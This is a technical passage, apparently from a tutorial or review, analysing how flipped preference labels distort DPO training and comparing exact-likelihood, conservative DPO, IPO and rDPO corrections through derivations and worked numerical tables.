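Most of the loss comes from the shrinkage, which lowers average reward by at least 0.17. The choice of pairs adds at most 0.04 to the loss, but also determines whether the policy's most likely answer is A or B.

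Longer chains of comparisons can distort the ranking more. Suppose one answer is 4 better than C and is compared only with C, while another is 3 better than C and is linked to it by three comparisons, each with a gap of 1. At ε = 0.2, DPO gives the first answer a lead of 1.32 over C and the second a lead of 1.71. It therefore ranks the second answer above the first, even though the flip rate is constant and DPO orders every compared pair correctly.

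A typical dataset has one pair per prompt, so no chain exists within a prompt. The inconsistency can still arise between prompts because the network uses the same parameters for all of them, but its size is harder to calculate.

Near-certain preferences are the most fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers three options where the first beats the third with probability 0.99 and the third beats the second with probability 0.02. If one trained model learns 0.9999 for the first comparison and another learns 0.9801, the probabilities they imply for the first option beating the second, under the Bradley–Terry model, are 99.5% and 50%. Flips easily produce errors of this size. At p = 0.9999, a 1% flip rate halves the margin from 9.2 to 4.6.

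### One label per pair: memorised flips

So far flips have only weakened preferences, because each pair had many labels and most were correct. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the label's direction, so training pushes every margin towards infinity if the policy is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. If p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the label favours the worse answer in 26% of such pairs, and for those the loss is minimised as the probability of the better answer goes to zero.

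The KL penalty does not prevent this, however large β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the penalty's weakness to the logit, which grows without limit as a preference probability approaches 1. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the logit about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91.

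This can happen even when true preferences are uncertain. Azar and colleagues give the example of an answer that wins 80% of the time but happens to win every comparison in a small sample. Even if each such pair gets three labels, all three agree 52% of the time.

RLHF is less vulnerable in practice. Azar and colleagues observe that reward models usually underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise the models. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy in the second stage. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

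*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives evidence of how far ordinary training goes towards this endpoint. In its DPO runs with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training rarely changed which of two answers the model ranked higher before overfitting. It mostly widened the margins of pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

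This suggests that a single flipped label seldom reverses the policy's ranking of two answers in a normal run, but it doesn't show that flips are harmless. The reference policy's log-ratio between two answers is often so large that the margin can move far in the wrong direction without changing the ranking.

### The pull of contradicted pairs

The gradient weight σ(−m) determines how fast flips take effect. Suppose the policy has learned from similar examples that one answer is better and gives it a margin of 2. A correct label on that pair has weight 0.12. A reversed label changes the margin in the loss to −2 and has weight 0.88, which is 7.4 times as large. In general the ratio is e^m, so flips gain relative influence as the policy learns the true preferences.

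Zhu and colleagues define the gradient bias as the average gradient on the noisy data minus the average gradient on the clean data. For DPO their formula simplifies, because the weights of a label and its reversal, σ(−m) and σ(m), always sum to 1. If clean labels always favour the better answer, the net push towards that answer is proportional to

σ(−m) − η.

The first term, from clean labels, starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. The second, from flipped labels, stays constant. They balance when m = log((1 − η)/η), the ceiling on margins found above. At that point, with a flip rate of 20%, the flipped labels supply half of the total pull on the margin.

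When the model memorises a flipped label, the margin in that label's direction becomes positive and the weight falls. The pairs with the highest weights at any moment therefore include the flips that the model has not yet memorised, together with correct labels that it has not yet learned and close calls that the better answer happened to lose. (The weight measures a label's pull in a single update; influence functions estimate its effect on the finished model.)

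Correctly labelled and flipped pairs are hard to separate by their loss. Liang and colleagues derive how close the policy's preference probabilities must be to their final values to guarantee that a correctly labelled pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. If 30% of labels are flipped, then for pairs on which the better answer wins 60% of the time, the probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values, which is demanding for a model in the middle of training.

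### Measured harm

The first systematic measurements came from Google Research. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained a much smaller policy, T5-Large, which has 770 million. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each prompt the supervised policy wrote eight answers, which the team grouped into four random pairs. The large reward model labelled the pairs, and the team then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

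- random noise reversed each label with a fixed probability;
- stochastic noise drew each label from a Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable temperature;
- Gaussian noise added random errors to the two reward scores before comparing them.

The outcome was the trained policy's win rate against the supervised policy, judged by the same reward model. At noise rates below 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Papers on robust training, including that of Liang and colleagues, often quote the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applies only to labels that are already close to random. Even at 45% noise, the trained policy beat the supervised one more than half the time, and its win rate fell slightly below half only when the labels were completely random.

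At equal noise rates, the three kinds of noise did similar damage. This is a little surprising because, with unlimited data, DPO recovers the true margins from Bradley–Terry labels at temperature 1, whereas random flips shrink them. The win rate may be too coarse to show the difference, since it depends only on which of two answers scores higher.

Raising β did not reduce the harm, and with some kinds of noise it made the summaries worse. Gao and colleagues connect this to the weakness of the KL penalty that Azar and colleagues described. That would explain why a larger β did not help, but not why it did damage. Shrinkage may explain the damage, because random flips already hold the policy closer to the reference than it should be, and a larger β holds it closer still. Higher dropout, another common form of regularisation, also hurt.

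Removing pairs with low confidence helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it discarded more than half of the data. It failed against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The confidence scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so the filter had nearly perfect information, whereas a real filter has to rely on a fallible model.

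The experiments are also old by late-2026 standards and used a tiny policy, so the shape of the curve is probably a safer guide than the numbers.

### A guarantee and its conditions

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, try to explain why moderate noise does so little damage. They consider prompts of two types with opposite preferred answers, each answer a single token. The network's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere in d dimensions, and the analysis trains only the last layer. The error is the share of new pairs on which the margin has the wrong sign. Their theorem covers DPO and two relatives with other loss functions, and bounds this error by

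c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant and γ measures how tightly the clusters are concentrated. The bound does not grow with the flip rate until ε comes close to one half. How close depends on the clusters and on the number of labels N, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to √(log N/N).

In the proof, all margins are zero at the start, so every label has the same weight. The first update moves the last layer along the difference between the average representations of the two labelled groups. On average, random flips scale that difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, and the sign of a margin depends only on the direction. The remaining error comes from sampling, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with clean data, this means 2.8 times as many labels at 20% flips, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%, which agrees with the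 steep losses that Gao and colleagues found at high noise rates.

The theorem's conditions are much more restrictive than its summary suggests. One requires the cosine of half the angle between the clusters to be less than γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always below 0.2. Another requires the tangent of that half-angle to be at most √(log N), where N is the number of labelled pairs. Together they require N to exceed e^24, or about 26 billion. The theorem also limits training time so tightly that the guarantee ends before any of DPO's margins exceeds about 0.01. It therefore covers only the very start of training on an impractically large dataset, before contradicted pairs gain appreciable extra weight.

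Im and Li expect the result to hold when flip rates vary between pairs, with the average rate in place of ε. That is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to the content, but systematic errors would change the direction of the first update as well as its length.

A second part of the theorem holds without any of these conditions. In this setup, reversing every label in a dataset reverses every prediction, so the expected error at flip rate 1 − ε is one minus the expected error at ε. The expected error is therefore one half at ε = 0.5, and the curve of expected error against ε has zero curvature there.

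The experiments support the general picture better than the bound does. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 labels, far fewer than the theorem requires, accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more labels. Im and Li then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express a particular attitude. Accuracy held up to larger flip rates on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average representations of the two groups were 18.3 apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups further and was more robust, while a smaller model separated them less and was less robust. These are classification tasks with very short answers, so they don't show how flips affect the quality of longer text.

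### A third of the labels "wrong" without a single flip

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measure how much disagreement Bradley–Terry randomness produces on its own. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to score 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then labelled each pair twice, once by the higher score and once by a random draw from the Bradley–Terry model. The two labels differed on 33.6% of pairs.

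That figure falls inside the 20–40% range that papers on robust training cite as the noise rate of real data, yet this dataset has a flip rate of zero. Given enough comparisons, DPO would recover the correct margins from these labels. If the 33.6% instead came from flipping, at a constant rate, labels that had always favoured the better answer, no margin could exceed 0.68.

Aouad and colleagues used the labels to train small reward models, then measured how much true reward a policy could gain by optimising against them. The gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory predicts the same growth with and without Bradley–Terry noise, but with a different constant. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the formula explained 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95% with noisy ones. These percentages measure how well the formula fits the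 shape of the curve, not how much reward was lost to noise.

The study chose the best of many sampled answers, or reweighted the samples according to the closed-form optimal policy from which DPO is derived. It did not train any policy with DPO. DPO fits its implicit reward with the same loss, so similar growth is plausible, but a DPO policy must also generalise to answers outside the comparisons without a separate reward model to score them.

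## Adding a flip rate to the likelihood, and smoothing the labels

Plain DPO shrinks margins on flipped data because its loss is derived as if the Bradley–Terry model alone produced every recorded label. The most direct remedy is to include flips in the model of how labels arise, then maximise the probability of the recorded labels under that model. This works only for some kinds of noise, because the intractable partition function Z(x) must still cancel.

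### Which noise models keep Z out of the loss

DPO's derivation still works under a noise model if the probability of the recorded label depends on the two rewards only through their difference. As in standard DPO, Z cancels from this difference, which equals the margin of π\*. The loss is then the negative log probability of the recorded label, with the policy's own margin m in place of the reward difference. That probability may also depend on the prompt, the wording of the answers or the annotator's identity, since a developer can observe all of these.

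The condition is also necessary. Suppose adding 1 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changed the probability of some label. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The same policy would then correspond to two different label probabilities, and no formula containing only the policy could give both.

With a constant flip rate ε, the probability q of the observed label depends only on the reward difference, because q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p and the clean-label probability p depends only on that difference. The same is true if an inattentive annotator tosses a coin on a fixed fraction λ of pairs, which is equivalent to a flip rate of λ/2. The curve that turns reward differences into probabilities need not be logistic; Chowdhury and colleagues also allow the cumulative normal distribution, for example.

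The test rules out a noise model in which annotators toss a coin only when both answers are bad. Suppose they do this when both rewards are below 1.5. In the example with three answers, A has reward 1 and C has reward 0, so A beats C half the time. If all three rewards rise by 1, A beats C 73% of the time, although the optimal policy is the same. A developer using this noise model would have to estimate Z(x) for every prompt or train a separate reward model. A simpler approximation is to predict careless labelling from the text, for instance from the length of the answers. This approximation passes the test because the flip rate depends on the text and not on the rewards.

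Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict a separate flip rate for each pair in roughly this way. One of their inputs is the average implicit reward of the two answers. Implicit rewards come from the policy, so the loss is computable. But at the optimum this average equals the average true reward minus β log Z(x), a term that would cancel if the input were a difference between the two rewards. The input can therefore be the same for a pair of bad answers to one prompt and a pair of good answers to another.

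A similar term appears when the noise is in numerical scores. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, use a variant of DPO that multiplies the log-ratio of each segment of an answer by a quality score. They lower the better answer's scores by a random amount and raise the worse answer's by the same amount. Inside the logistic function, this subtracts a multiple of the *sum* of the two log-ratios. Although this sum is computable, comparisons between answers carry no information about the corresponding sum of rewards.

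A noise model can pass the test and still be inaccurate. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove Liang and colleagues' claim that one-sided flips are equivalent to symmetric ones. The equivalent symmetric flip rate is the average of the rates for the two directions, each weighted by how often the corresponding answer truly wins.

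This averaging fails when the flips favour one kind of answer, as in the earlier example of annotators who reverse half of a short answer's wins. With the average flip rate of 45%, the short answer should win 54% of recorded comparisons, but it wins 45%. Averaging also fails in Nishimori and colleagues' motivating case, where an annotator favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. A model with two flip rates would fit these labels and also keep Z out of the loss.

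### The exact likelihood of a noisy label

With a constant flip rate, the probability of the recorded label is the formula for q with σ(m) in place of p. Taking the negative logarithm gives

loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

At ε = 0 this is the DPO loss. The idea predates DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) points out that giving each annotator a separate rate turns it into Crowd-BT, a model from 2013. Xu and colleagues use the same loss with a separate ε for each pair.

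With many labels per pair and the correct ε, minimising this loss recovers the clean preference p. The loss is lowest when the bracket, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m), equals the observed share q. Since q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, this happens exactly when σ(m) = p. For example, at ε = 0.2, an answer with p = 0.9 wins 74% of its recorded comparisons. Correcting for the flips gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, so its margin returns to 2.20. The correction also restores the additivity that flips destroy. In the three-answer example, the margins are again 1, 1 and 2, so a single reward function fits all three pairs.

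Chowdhury and colleagues criticise this loss as biased because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. The two losses are still minimised by the same policy if the policy can represent the clean preferences, but may be minimised by different policies if it cannot. Chowdhury and colleagues propose rDPO, which avoids this problem because its average over random flips equals the clean DPO loss for every policy.

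The exact likelihood also limits the loss from any single label. For ε below one half, the bracketed term always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the loss never exceeds −log ε. At ε = 0.2 this bound is 1.61, whereas the DPO loss grows without limit as the model disagrees more strongly with a label.

Differentiating with respect to m gives the gradient weight:

(1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / [(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

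When the policy strongly contradicts a label, the margin is very negative, σ(m) in the numerator is close to zero and the denominator is close to ε, so the weight is close to zero. At a margin of −5 and ε = 0.2, the weight is 0.02, compared with 0.99 for DPO. The weight peaks at m = −½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is −0.69 at ε = 0.2, so the labels with the most influence are those that the policy mildly contradicts. In effect, the loss reduces a label's weight according to the probability that it is wrong, which other methods compute explicitly for each pair.

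Under plain DPO, a flipped label on a pair with margin m has e^m times the weight of a correct one. With a flip rate ε in the likelihood, this ratio can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 4 at ε = 0.2. At that rate there are four correct labels for each flipped one, so if clean labels always favour the better answer, the total weight of the flipped labels never exceeds that of the correct ones.

The weight fades just as much for correct labels that the policy has not yet learned. If the policy has generalised wrongly from other prompts and reached a margin of −5 on a correctly labelled pair, training on that pair will do very little to correct the error.

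The exact likelihood does not prevent memorisation either. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the label's direction. At ε = 0.2, it falls from 0.69 at a margin of 0 towards 0.22. A sufficiently flexible policy therefore still drives every margin to infinity, including those on flipped pairs, though more slowly than under DPO. Where the policy already strongly prefers the response that a flipped label rejects, the margin may hardly move within a normal run.

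### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed a different use of ε in a 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. His loss, conservative DPO (cDPO), is a weighted average of the DPO losses for the label and for its reverse:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers. It trains the policy to give the recorded label a probability of 1 − ε, instead of the probability of 1 that plain DPO targets.

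Chowdhury and colleagues also derive the conservative loss from the exact likelihood. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the conservative loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. The two are equal at m = 0, where σ(m) = σ(−m), but the bound is loose on pairs whose labels the model contradicts. At a margin of −5 and ε = 0.2, the exact loss is 1.59, the conservative loss is 4.01 and the DPO loss is 5.01. Minimising the bound is therefore a poor substitute for minimising the exact loss on the pairs where flips do most harm.

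Since −log σ(−m) = m − log σ(m), the conservative loss can also be written as −log σ(m) + εm. It is the DPO loss plus a constant charge on the margin, and its gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε. For ε = 0.2 the three weights compare as follows:

| Margin in the label's direction | DPO | Exact likelihood | Conservative DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
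| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The conservative weight reaches zero where σ(−m) = ε, so a pair labelled once has a finite target margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2 and 2.20 at ε = 0.1. Beyond the target the weight is negative, and updates pull the margin back. If the model memorises a flipped label at ε = 0.2, the margin in favour of the truly better answer therefore stops at −1.39 instead of falling towards minus infinity. This protects against overfitting, but a finite margin can still mean a very large change in the policy. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, reaching the target multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 9^10, about 3.5 billion.

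Smoothing does not undo the flips. If an answer wins a share q of its recorded comparisons, the conservative loss is lowest where

σ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

Smoothing applies the flip formula a second time, to labels that are already noisy. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the flips lower the share of labels favouring the answer to 0.74, and smoothing lowers it to 0.644. The margin should be 2.20, but plain DPO gives 1.05 and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, gives 0.59.

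A random flip replaces the DPO loss for a label with the loss for its reverse, so the conservative loss is the average DPO loss after a further fraction ε of the labels has been flipped at random. Smoothing therefore moves the share of labels favouring a response towards one half, although recovering the clean preference requires moving it away. The deviation from one half ends up (1 − 2ε)² times its clean size, so at ε = 0.4 only 4% of it is left, and no margin can exceed 0.08.

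In Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test with 40% of labels flipped, conservative DPO had a slightly lower mean reward than plain DPO (0.83 against 0.88). This fits the prediction, though individual rewards varied widely. A lower β can offset much of the extra shrinkage on close pairs, so a developer who tunes β anyway loses less than the formula suggests and keeps the finite target.

The loss is easy to adopt. In torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, it takes one extra term and a setting called label_smoothing. An older version of the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, listed conservative DPO under the same setting and described the value as the probability that labels are noisy. The library's newer guide, *DPO Trainer*, lists the setting only for other losses, including rDPO, where the value is also the flip probability. The same value shrinks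 margins in conservative DPO but enlarges them in rDPO.

### IPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) also gives each label a finite target, but changes the objective to do so. Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives that maximise

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ that supplied the answers in the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. (They write τ for β.) If Ψ is the logit and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, so the policy maximises the average probability that its answer beats one drawn from μ. That probability can't exceed 1, so even a perfectly certain preference has a limited pull against the KL penalty.

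The best policy follows from the same formula as before, with this average win probability as the reward. Write p(y ≻ μ) for the probability that y beats a random answer from μ. The margin between two answers is then

m = p(y₁ ≻ μ) − p(y₂ ≻ μ).

To learn this from individual labels, Azar and colleagues enter every comparison twice. With the winner first, the target margin is 1, and with the loser first, it is 0. The midpoint of these two demands is a margin of ½ for the winner, which gives, up to a constant factor,

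loss = (m − ½)².

The target is ½ for every pair, regardless of β, so the log-ratio between the two answers changes by 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 this multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 150, whereas conservative DPO at ε = 0.1 multiplies it by about 3.5 billion. Label smoothing would give the same target at ε of about 0.38.

Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO in a simulation with three answers, in which each pair had one label and the labels gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the winner at every β. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as β increased.

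Flipping labels at a constant rate ε can shrink all of IPO's margins by the same factor. If the dataset contains only one pair of answers, and one answer wins a share p of the comparisons before flips and q after them, the squared loss is lowest at a margin of m = q − ½. Since q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), flips multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, it falls from 0.40 to 0.24. With more pairs, the same factor applies to every margin, because scaling the targets of a least-squares problem scales its solution equally. This also holds for log-linear policies, whose margins are linear in the parameters, but not in general for a full neural network.

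Flips at a constant rate therefore have the same effect on IPO as a larger β. With enough data, training IPO on labels with 20% flips at β = 0.6 gives the same policy as training it on clean labels at β = 1. Lowering β in this way corrects all of IPO's margins, but it corrects DPO's margins only on close pairs. Flips also leave IPO's ranking of answers unchanged, whereas they can make DPO change the order of two answers that were never compared directly.

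But IPO can get such rankings wrong even on clean labels, because win probabilities do not add up along a chain as rewards do. In the earlier example, one answer has a reward 4 higher than C's and is compared only with C. Another has a reward 3 higher and is linked to C by three comparisons with gaps of 1. With clean labels, IPO gives the first a lead of σ(4) − ½ = 0.48 over C and the second a lead of 3 × 0.23 = 0.69, so the worse answer ranks higher. DPO makes this mistake only when labels flip. Azar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both answers in each pair are independent draws from μ.

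IPO also does not limit the gradient from a label that the policy contradicts. The gradient is proportional to 1 − 2m, which grows without bound as m becomes more negative. In practice the targets keep margins small, so extreme values should be rare. But even at a margin of 0.4 in favour of the better answer, a flipped label produces a gradient nine times as large as a correct one.

According to Hugging Face's older documentation, its library's IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer, whereas Azar and colleagues' derivation sums them. Averaging divides each answer's log Z(x) term by that answer's length, so the terms no longer cancel when the lengths differ. It also makes the target a gap per token. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 per token, or 500 in total for a pair of 100-token answers, so a β chosen for one version won't work for the other.

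### Choosing a method when ε is uncertain

The exact likelihood suits a developer who has a good estimate of the flip rate and needs accurate margins, on a dataset where many labels bear on each preference. Those labels can be repeated judgements of one pair or similar pairs from which the model generalises. It is unforgiving if the estimate is too high. For an answer with p = 0.9 on data with 20% flips, the margin should be 2.20, and the two losses built on ε give:

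| Value of ε in the loss | Exact likelihood | Conservative DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | Unlimited | 0.39 |

With the exact likelihood, the fitted margin becomes infinite once 1 − ε falls to the observed share of 0.74, because even an answer that is certain to be preferred would be recorded as winning only 1 − ε of the time. The clearer the preference, the less ε can be overestimated before this happens. If the better answer always wins with clean labels, any overestimate of ε makes the margin infinite.

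Conservative DPO errs towards caution at every setting. It is most useful for datasets with one label per pair and training runs with several passes through the data, where memorisation is a bigger danger than shrinkage. In these cases, it makes sense to choose ε by performance on held-out data, as with any other regularisation setting, rather than setting it to an estimated flip rate. IPO suits the same datasets when the developer wants β to control how far the policy moves. It doesn't need an estimate of ε if the flip rate is roughly constant and the developer tunes β on reliable labels.

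## A corrected loss in which flips cancel on average

Chowdhury and colleagues designed the robust DPO (rDPO) loss so that its average over random label flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. It is the only loss with this property when the flip rate is known and constant.

### Solving for the loss

Take one pair and one policy. Let L₁ be the plain DPO loss for the clean label and L₂ the loss for its reverse. The dataset shows the clean label with probability 1 − ε and the reverse with probability ε. Call the corrected losses for these two labels ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. The average has to come out right whichever of the two labels is the clean one, which gives two equations:

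(1 − ε)ℓ₁ + εℓ₂ = L₁

(1 − ε)ℓ₂ + εℓ₁ = L₂.

Multiply the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. The ℓ₂ terms cancel, and the factor left on ℓ₁ is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by it gives the rDPO loss for a recorded label:

loss = [(1 − ε) L(label) − ε L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε).

The derivation also proves that the loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over flips equals the clean DPO loss. This holds for every policy, not only the best one, because the derivation works for any values of L₁ and L₂.

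Suppose the policy has a margin of 1 in favour of the better answer and the flip rate ε is 0.2. The DPO loss is 0.313 for a correct label and 1.313 for a flipped one, so its average on the noisy data is 0.513. The corresponding rDPO losses are −0.020 and 1.647. Their average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the DPO loss on clean data.

The correction comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2013 paper on binary classification that Natarajan wrote with other colleagues. A preference label is also binary, so the formula carries over. The 2013 version allows a different flip rate for each class, which makes it useful for biased annotators. Take the earlier example in which annotators reverse half of the shorter answer's wins and none of the longer answer's. The corrected loss is then 2L(short) − L(long) when the record favours the short answer, and plain L(long) otherwise.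 A short answer that would win 90% of clean comparisons wins 45% of the recorded ones, and the average loss is

0.45 × [2L(short) − L(long)] + 0.55 × L(long) = 0.9 L(short) + 0.1 L(long),

which is what clean labels would have given. But the developer has to know both rates and which kind of answer each applies to.

Chowdhury and colleagues motivate the formula differently. They look for an unnormalised preference probability whose log-odds equal the clean ones, and choose σ(m)^(1−ε)/σ(−m)^ε. This has the right log-odds, but so does any expression σ(m)^a/σ(−m)^b with a + b = 1, including σ(m), which gives plain DPO. The unbiasedness requirement singles out rDPO from this family.

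For the logistic loss the formula simplifies. Since L(reversed label) = L(label) + m,

loss = −log σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] m.

Conservative DPO adds εm to the DPO loss, where m is the margin, while rDPO subtracts a multiple of m. This makes rDPO equivalent to label smoothing with a negative rate, which is −1/3 at ε = 0.2. The negative rate moves the share of labels that favour an answer away from one half, which undoes the effect of the flips.

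### Larger pushes from right and wrong labels

Differentiating the simplified loss gives the gradient weight

σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε),

which is DPO's weight plus a constant. The constant is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.33 at 20% and 2 at 40%.

The next table compares four losses at ε = 0.2 on a pair where the policy already favours the better answer by a margin of 2. A correct label agrees with the policy (m = 2), and a flipped label contradicts it (m = −2). The last column shows the average push on the margin, assuming clean labels always favour the better answer. Pushes from correct labels count as positive and those from flipped labels as negative.

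| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push towards the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | −0.081 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.086 | 0.232 | 0.023 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.081 | 0.681 | −0.201 |
| rDPO | 0.453 | 1.214 | 0.119 |

DPO on clean labels would push with a strength of 0.119, and only rDPO reproduces that figure, even though it gives a flipped label more weight than the other losses do. The added constant raises every label's weight by 0.333. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones four to one at this flip rate, so the net gain is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.333 = 0.2, which is exactly the amount by which the flips had reduced DPO's push.

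Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that on a flipped pair, rDPO moves the policy in the wrong direction more strongly than DPO does. The method does not identify which labels are wrong. It relies on correct labels to outweigh the damage, either on the same pair or on similar pairs that share the network's parameters.

On a single pair, rDPO and the exact likelihood balance correct and flipped labels in the same way. In both, the flipped label in the table has 2.7 times the weight of the correct one, and for any margin the ratio is

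[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)] / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m)],

which can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε. They differ in how much weight they give one pair relative to another. The exact likelihood nearly ignores pairs on which the policy is confident, whether the label agrees or not. At ε = 0.2, rDPO gives every label a weight between 0.33 and 1.33. It can therefore still correct a confident mistake on a correctly labelled pair.

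The price is noisier training. The variance of the rDPO loss over flips is

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)².

Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the corrected loss by 1 − 2ε, which removes the denominator, and note that the variance of this version stays bounded as ε approaches one half if the margins are bounded. This offers limited reassurance, because the multiplication also shrinks the average loss towards zero.

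The noise in the updates matters more. The push on a pair's margin varies between labels with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.67 at 20% flips and 2.45 at 40%. The average push in the table is 0.119. Averaging over independent labels reduces the noise to that size only after about 31 labels at 20% flips and about 420 at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues also argue that the larger weights bring the policy to its optimum faster. Some of that speed-up is just a larger step size. At the start of training, every rDPO weight is 0.5/(1 − 2ε), so when 40% of labels are flipped, each update is five times as large as DPO's. AdamW, the default optimiser in Hugging Face's library, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which removes most of such a constant factor.

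### A loss without a lower bound

The rDPO loss for a pair has no lower bound, whereas the DPO loss never falls below zero. This is because the bonus on the margin m keeps growing even when −log σ(m) is close to zero. At ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss is −1.66 at a margin of 5 and −3.33 at a margin of 10.

With many labels per pair this does no harm, because labels in the other direction carry a matching penalty. With one label per pair, there may be nothing to stop the margin from growing, and rDPO then memorises flipped labels more readily than plain DPO. DPO's weight fades as the model fits a label, falling to 0.007 at a margin of 5, where rDPO's is still 0.34. If a network could move each pair's margin separately, ordinary gradient descent would increase DPO's margins roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and rDPO's in direct proportion to the number of updates.

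In a real network the pairs share parameters, so the updates from correct and flipped labels on similar pairs partly cancel. They cancel more when the network generalises across pairs than when it memorises individual labels. The loss itself doesn't protect against flipped labels, so a developer has to add protection through early stopping, few passes through the data or a limit on the margins.

The same correction applied to another loss need not have this defect. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their formula also works for identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss is (m − ½)². Substituting it gives

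[(1 − ε)(m − ½)² − ε(m + ½)²]/(1 − 2ε) = (m − ½/(1 − 2ε))² + a constant.

The correction only raises IPO's target margin from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.83 at 20% flips and 2.5 at 40%. The target stays finite, and the loss keeps a lower bound. For a model class that can scale its margins freely, this has the same effect as lowering β, which already corrects IPO for constant flips. By contrast, the corrected version of the hinge loss in SLiC, another direct method, has no lower bound, and neither does DPO's corrected loss.

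Chowdhury and colleagues extend the idea to full rankings. If a ranking of K answers is replaced, with probability ε, by a different one chosen at random, the corrected loss subtracts a small multiple of the loss for every other possible ranking. There are 23 other rankings for four answers and more than 360,000 for nine, so the formula is practical only for short rankings.

In 2025, Shashidhar and colleagues applied the correction to 2D-DPO, the variant that scores each segment of an answer. Their printed formula has the same loss in both terms, which reduces it to the uncorrected loss. The second term should use the reversed label.

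### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Write ε′ for the flip rate that a developer puts into the loss, and q for the share of recorded comparisons that an answer wins. For a pair with many labels, the average rDPO loss is lowest where

σ(m) = (q − ε′)/(1 − 2ε′).

If ε′ is the true rate, the right-hand side is the clean probability p. The exact likelihood has the same solution, so on such a pair the two methods share the same sensitivity to ε′. If the true flip rate is 10%, the formula gives:

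| Assumed flip rate | Fitted probability, p = 0.60 | Fitted probability, p = 0.80 | Fitted probability, p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
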